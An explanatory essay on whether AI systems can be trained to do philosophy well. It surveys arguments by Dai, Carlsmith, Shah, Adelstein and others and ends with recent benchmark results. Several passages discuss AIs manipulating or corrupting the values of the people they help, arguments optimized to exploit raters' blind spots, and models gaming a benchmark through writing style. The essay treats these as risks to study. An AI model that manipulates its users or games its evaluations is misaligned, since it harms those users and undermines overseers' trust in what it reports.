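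Christiano wondered what AI added to this scenario, since ordinary humans who never built AI would face the same race. He thought people had become much better at coordinating over history and could probably avoid such a race. Dai replied that they hadn't even managed nuclear disarmament, which seemed to him a vastly easier problem.

By 2019, Dai had accepted that his list was incomplete. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he added two routes that others had suggested and said they made him slightly more optimistic. One is a long reflection, in which everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before people colonize space, and humans spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AIs. This removes the deadline, but it requires an agreement that lasts longer than any government has.

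In the other route, AIs are corrigible, meaning that they help their users and let them correct mistakes. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and get them a fair share of the universe while they work on it. The future will be mostly good only if there are enough of these users and nobody's philosophical ignorance causes a disaster before they finish. Christiano had been defending something close to this.

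Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, was most optimistic about this route and thought it might "just work". Dai objected that powerful AIs could corrupt people's values, either because somebody wants them to or by accident. Shah saw deliberate corruption as mainly a problem of incentives, to be handled through policy. He thought that users who cared about philosophy would also think about accidental corruption, and that their AIs would be careful if told to be.

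Dai then asked what a careful AI should do if the questions it asks its user can change the user's values. Shah suggested that the AI could put off such questions while it helped the user develop a theory of value corruption. But the AI has to know which questions to put off before it has the theory. Shah also said that Dai's objections applied equally to Dai's three original approaches. Dai disagreed, because an AI that understood metaphilosophy, or consulted an idealized human, might later be able to undo the damage to its user.

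Shah's best point was that people with a corrigible AI could use it to work on metaphilosophy, which should be easier than doing so without one. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is bad at philosophy won't help much with it, but will greatly speed up technology. Shah guessed that AI might instead narrow the gap between philosophical and technological progress, because humans are only barely capable of philosophy and there is more room to improve on them there. He called these "extremely fragile and probably wrong intuitions" and removed his optimism about this route from the newsletter.

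### Taking the next steps well

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that people don't have to solve these problems in advance, even indirectly. He agrees with Dai that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, decision theory and other philosophical questions. But he thinks people discussing AI alignment have often confused making AI safe with "solving the whole future ahead of time". In his view, people have never known where their path leads, and advanced AI doesn't require them to find out. They need to "take the next few steps well", with AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and help civilization handle later problems.

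Carlsmith also points out that most philosophical mistakes aren't permanent. People probably make them all the time about what counts as honest or who counts as a person, and society keeps functioning, though the mistakes can do a lot of harm. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognize that it shouldn't kill everyone, and it can often ask when it is unsure about a harder case. Some hard cases may also matter less because they are unusual. For example, someone who values life doesn't have to care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive.

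This contradicts the step in Dai's argument from a wrong theory to bad decisions "for eternity". But Carlsmith makes exceptions for mistakes that might become permanent, such as mistakes in early decisions about who may settle space or how to govern the world after advanced AI. The exception he discusses most is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict that a person will say yes to one wording of a question and no to another. It can't find out which wording is manipulative by asking the person, because it would have to choose a wording for that question too.

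Dai had raised nearly the same problem with Shah seven years earlier. Carlsmith would like to first build AIs that reliably don't go rogue, then use them to work out the more delicate philosophy. He worries that manipulation has to be addressed sooner, because the AIs helping with this work could already manipulate the people they help. So his next few steps include solving at least one hard philosophical problem, though far fewer than a singleton would have to solve.

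In a comment under the essay, Dai asked what would happen if AIs became more competent than humans in most areas but lagged behind in philosophy. He thought it would then be too late to pause. He later noticed one narrow way out, in which the AIs might realize they are bad at philosophy, understand why this matters, and support a pause themselves. He expected AIs to also lack this kind of strategic competence by default, but thought this might be somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

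## Can an AI be trained to do philosophy well?

Today's language models come close to the black-box approach in Dai's 2013 post, though the post doesn't describe anything like them, because nobody has to know what philosophical reasoning is to train them. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, some of it philosophy. People then rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, much as in Christiano's design for an AI that learns to earn high scores from an overseer.

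Language models already argue about philosophy while people can still study and retrain them, so Dai was at least partly mistaken to fear that a black-box AI would need superhuman power before its philosophical abilities started to work. But a language model learns from what people happened to write down and from raters who may spend only minutes on an answer, whereas Christiano's simulated person would have had thousands of years to think.

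### A machine that can always revise its answer

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai explains why he wouldn't trust a trained copy of human philosophy. He compares philosophy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writes its answer and stops, but a General Turing Machine can edit what it has written. It solves a problem if it makes a finite number of edits and the last version is correct, even if it never stops running.

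Suppose such a machine has to decide whether some claim is true of every whole number. It writes "true", then checks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and changes its answer to "false" if it finds an exception. It makes at most one edit and always ends up with the right answer. But as long as the output is "true", a reader can't tell whether the claim holds or the machine just hasn't reached an exception yet.

If this machine were the only way to answer some very important questions, Dai would want to find out how it works and make many copies. Failing that, someone could train a machine-learning system on its observable behavior. Dai sees two problems with this. The machine may have an internal state that nobody can observe, and nobody can know that the copy is good enough without understanding the original. In the example, a copy that always writes "true" matches the original until the original finds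 an exception.

Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and their thinking changes a hidden state that affects how they do both later. For instance, a philosopher who reads Gettier's counterexamples may start checking every definition of knowledge for lucky guesses without ever writing down that habit.

Evaluation looks like the easiest part to learn. Dai thought proposing ideas was hard to learn because there are too few examples, and updating the hidden state was hard because nobody can observe it. A developer could train a model to predict experts' ratings of arguments, then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thought there was some chance that this would work well, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other parts wouldn't lead to disaster in the long run.

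Language models have weakened his point about proposing ideas, since they can write as many philosophical arguments as anyone wants to read, though whether any are new and important is a separate question. The hidden state is a harder problem, because a published paper contains an argument but usually not the change in judgment that led to it. A model could therefore imitate the papers very well without learning to change its judgment in the same way.

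### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks the part of philosophy that matters most for AI alignment is extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers usually revise a general theory or their intuitions about particular cases until the two fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium. An AI that tries to be honest will need to do something similar, because it will face choices that no honest person has faced.

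He wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. For example, people who start from the same values could develop them in different directions and disagree about whether it is all right to use pigs in medical experiments. We might care which direction an AI takes even if we can't describe our own. If so, teaching an AI philosophy might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

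Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do human-like philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects the capability to come eventually, because an AI that is better than humans at everything is also better at this. He would still like to have it early enough to help with safety research. He considers disposition the main problem, because an AI may know exactly how people would extend the concept of honesty and still extend it differently.

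Small differences between an AI's philosophy and ours needn't matter. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman version of honesty, and refines it using "schmilosophy". It could still behave honestly in every case that matters. The danger comes from cases that are both subtle and important, and his main example is manipulation. Besides the problem of how to word a question, an AI may face situations too complicated for humans to understand, or may have no time to ask. It will also be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers, so familiar rules about persuasion may not help much. Dai is more pessimistic about this example, and writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take at least several decades.

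Most of the methods Carlsmith proposes are ones he would also use for other research that is hard to check, and AIs would help with all of them. Developers could collect examples of excellent human philosophy, preferably of people applying a concept to a new case as they encounter it, since most academic papers are about theory. They could also train related skills such as logic and forecasting. The best human philosophers could judge reasoning that they couldn't have produced themselves, and scalable oversight, which uses AIs to help people judge work that is too hard for them, might extend this further. Researchers could also let AIs reflect on their values in a contained setting to see what they conclude, and use tools for looking inside a model to check how it reasons.

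He admits that philosophy may be harder than the other cases. People can grade old forecasts and use the results to improve new ones, but they never get such feedback in ethics. One reader also thought that building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy could be a philosophical mistake, because some philosophers reject the method.

### Dai's five objections

In the comments, Dai replied that the essay didn't emphasize the difficulties enough. His first concern was that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that feedback in philosophy has no trustworthy ultimate grounding. It was far from clear to him that existing or foreseeable methods could solve this.

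He also thought human evaluations weren't safe under superhuman optimization. Suppose an AI writes a million arguments and training favors the one that philosophers rate highest. That may be the best argument, or it may be the one that best exploits the philosophers' blind spots, and a longer search makes the second more likely. Carlsmith's essay offers a partial answer: a concept only has to withstand the optimization an AI actually applies to it. An AI that tries to be honest applies less optimization to the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. This helps with how an AI uses a concept, but less with training, where developers usually want the highest ratings they can get.

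Third, he objected that scalable oversight seemed underwhelming so far, at least in public reports, and faced special difficulties in philosophy. For example, two AIs can debate a proof until they reach a step that a human can check, but a philosophical debate may never reach such a step. Fourth, he argued that an AI might seem philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.

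Dai's last objection is that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so much. They disagree even within analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, and far more across the world. An AI's builders apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, make the AI reproduce the full range of traditions, or find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy to use to that of whom an AI should be aligned to, and takes no strong stand on either. That seems reasonable for an essay about technique, but developers who collect ratings still have to choose the raters.

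### Could AIs teach each other?

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives odds of about 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He expects AIs to get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they don't reach them.

One of his arguments is that evolution never selected people for true philosophical beliefs, yet people ended up with some, so developers should do better because they will aim at philosophical competence more directly. But this assumes we can tell which of our beliefs are knowledge. His examples include the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps, then wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. He claims to know that when she wakes, she should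 give heads a probability of one third. A reader of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* used stubbornness about the same answer to illustrate how easily people get stuck in philosophy.

Adelstein suggests an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to produce a better AI philosopher, which grades the next generation, and so on. The ladder works if judges can recognize philosophy that is somewhat better than their own. Adelstein thinks they can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to do philosophy at his level.

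Dai thinks people often can't recognize good philosophy. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for the research group Forethought, was also skeptical that AIs evaluating each other in this way would work well enough. Errors can also build up. If each step has a 5 percent chance of adding a mistake that later judges can't detect, ten steps have about a 40 percent chance of adding at least one. AI judges may also have biases of their own. If a judge prefers work that resembles its own, the ladder will partly reward AIs for resembling their judges.

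Adelstein would also train several different AIs and trust them where they converge. A commenter had suggested a similar approach to Dai in 2019, in which researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with each other and with human reasoning kept out of the training data, and act on answers that most of the models considered acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on "entire classes of philosophical problems", and that nobody would test for this because nobody had realized those problems exist.

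This objection is strong against the ladder. Every AI on it learns from human writing and human graders, so the AIs may well share human mistakes. Their agreement can rule out an error that only one of them makes, but not one they all inherited. Adelstein himself also worries that an ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian, so the ladder might not even produce agreement.

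Adelstein thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", which are general approaches to reasoning. One might weigh intuitions heavily, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data a little less well. The developers would see which constitution does best on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the AI that uses it about philosophy.

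This plan tests the AIs against real outcomes, so it can expose some errors that they all share. But it only exposes bad habits of reasoning that affect their answers to checkable questions. If two AIs forecast equally well but disagree about Parfit's world of a trillion barely worthwhile lives, no forecast will show which is right. Adelstein concedes that ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions, but hopes superintelligent AIs would at least be free of common human biases such as ignoring the scale of a problem. The plan also starts with several superintelligent AIs, so it comes too late to keep the first ones from manipulating people.

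Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy's methods aren't very different from those of other sciences. If so, AIs that can automate science should be able to automate philosophy too. And if philosophers advance by small steps, many copies of an AI could work on separate parts at the same time. A commenter asked why, in that case, people make faster progress in mathematics and science than in philosophy, and have more success making AI good at those fields. Dai found it "suspicious" that the same AI methods would work equally well for science and philosophy. Many copies of one model may also all make the same mistake. An experiment would probably expose the mistake in chemistry, but philosophers can rarely run such a test.

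### How well do current models do?

The contrast with mathematics is now very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. A model can write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a developer can reward it for correct proofs without asking people to judge them.

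Models do much worse at a task that can only be graded by opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. An AI wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each prompt individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final 92 pairs of proposals included only judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about and scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

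A score of 60% means about 55 pairs right, while random guessing would get 46 on average. The margin of error is around 10 percentage points, so the test can show that models trail the experts but is poor at ranking the models. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain most of the results. However, the models may not have had a fair opportunity. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

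*TASTE* measures judgment about research, and a good philosopher might be bad at it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test, which combines three benchmarks of reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. Random guessing scores 0 and the highest possible score is 100, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible answers would get about 91, because the human ratings in one of the benchmarks are noisy. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. But Opus 5 was near chance on *TASTE*, so either judging arguments and judging research proposals are quite different skills, or *TASTE*'s 92 pairs are too few to tell.

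Models do best on the decision theory benchmark, which contributes 20 percent of the index. It has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which somebody can predict the model's choice or the model deals with copies of itself. Fable 5 got 98 percent right, and according to the research group Epoch AI, random guessing gets 40 percent. These questions all have objectively correct answers. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and that question is among another 130 that the index doesn't score. A model can therefore get nearly every scored question right and still give what Dai considers the wrong answer to that one.

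A consistency test makes up another 20 percent of the index. If one copy of a model gives a claim a probability of 30 percent, another copy shouldn't give a probability of 40 percent to that claim and a second claim both being true. Inconsistent answers are a bad sign, but copies can also make the same mistake, so consistency doesn't show that a model is right.

The remaining 60 percent comes from a collection of 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts. Models try to match experts' ratings of these arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the collection, Cooper and colleagues explain that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. For example, a defender and a critic of utilitarianism can both see that infinite amounts of value cause trouble for the theory, and that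 this hardly matters if the defender was only talking about finite cases.

One of their examples shows how a model can fail. A position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie really ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and one can report a moral belief without sharing it. The moral claim enters through premise 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion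 without much thought. They found that showing models worked examples prevented some of these failures.

A high score could also be misleading. In the 2025 version, the long critiques written by experts were almost always strong and those by models were disproportionately weak, so a model might score well by recognizing the writing style. The standard of correctness is mostly one person's judgment, since Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the newer version. Other experts agree with her ratings much more than models do, but four of the six raters in 2025 were also authors of the paper, and a small group of colleagues can make the same mistakes.

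The ratings test only evaluation, the part of Dai's three-part model that he thought easiest to learn. Cooper and colleagues can also have one model write a new argument and another rate it, and they hope to add this to the index later. None of their three benchmarks tests whether a model's judgment improves as it works through a problem over months or years, as a philosopher's sometimes does.
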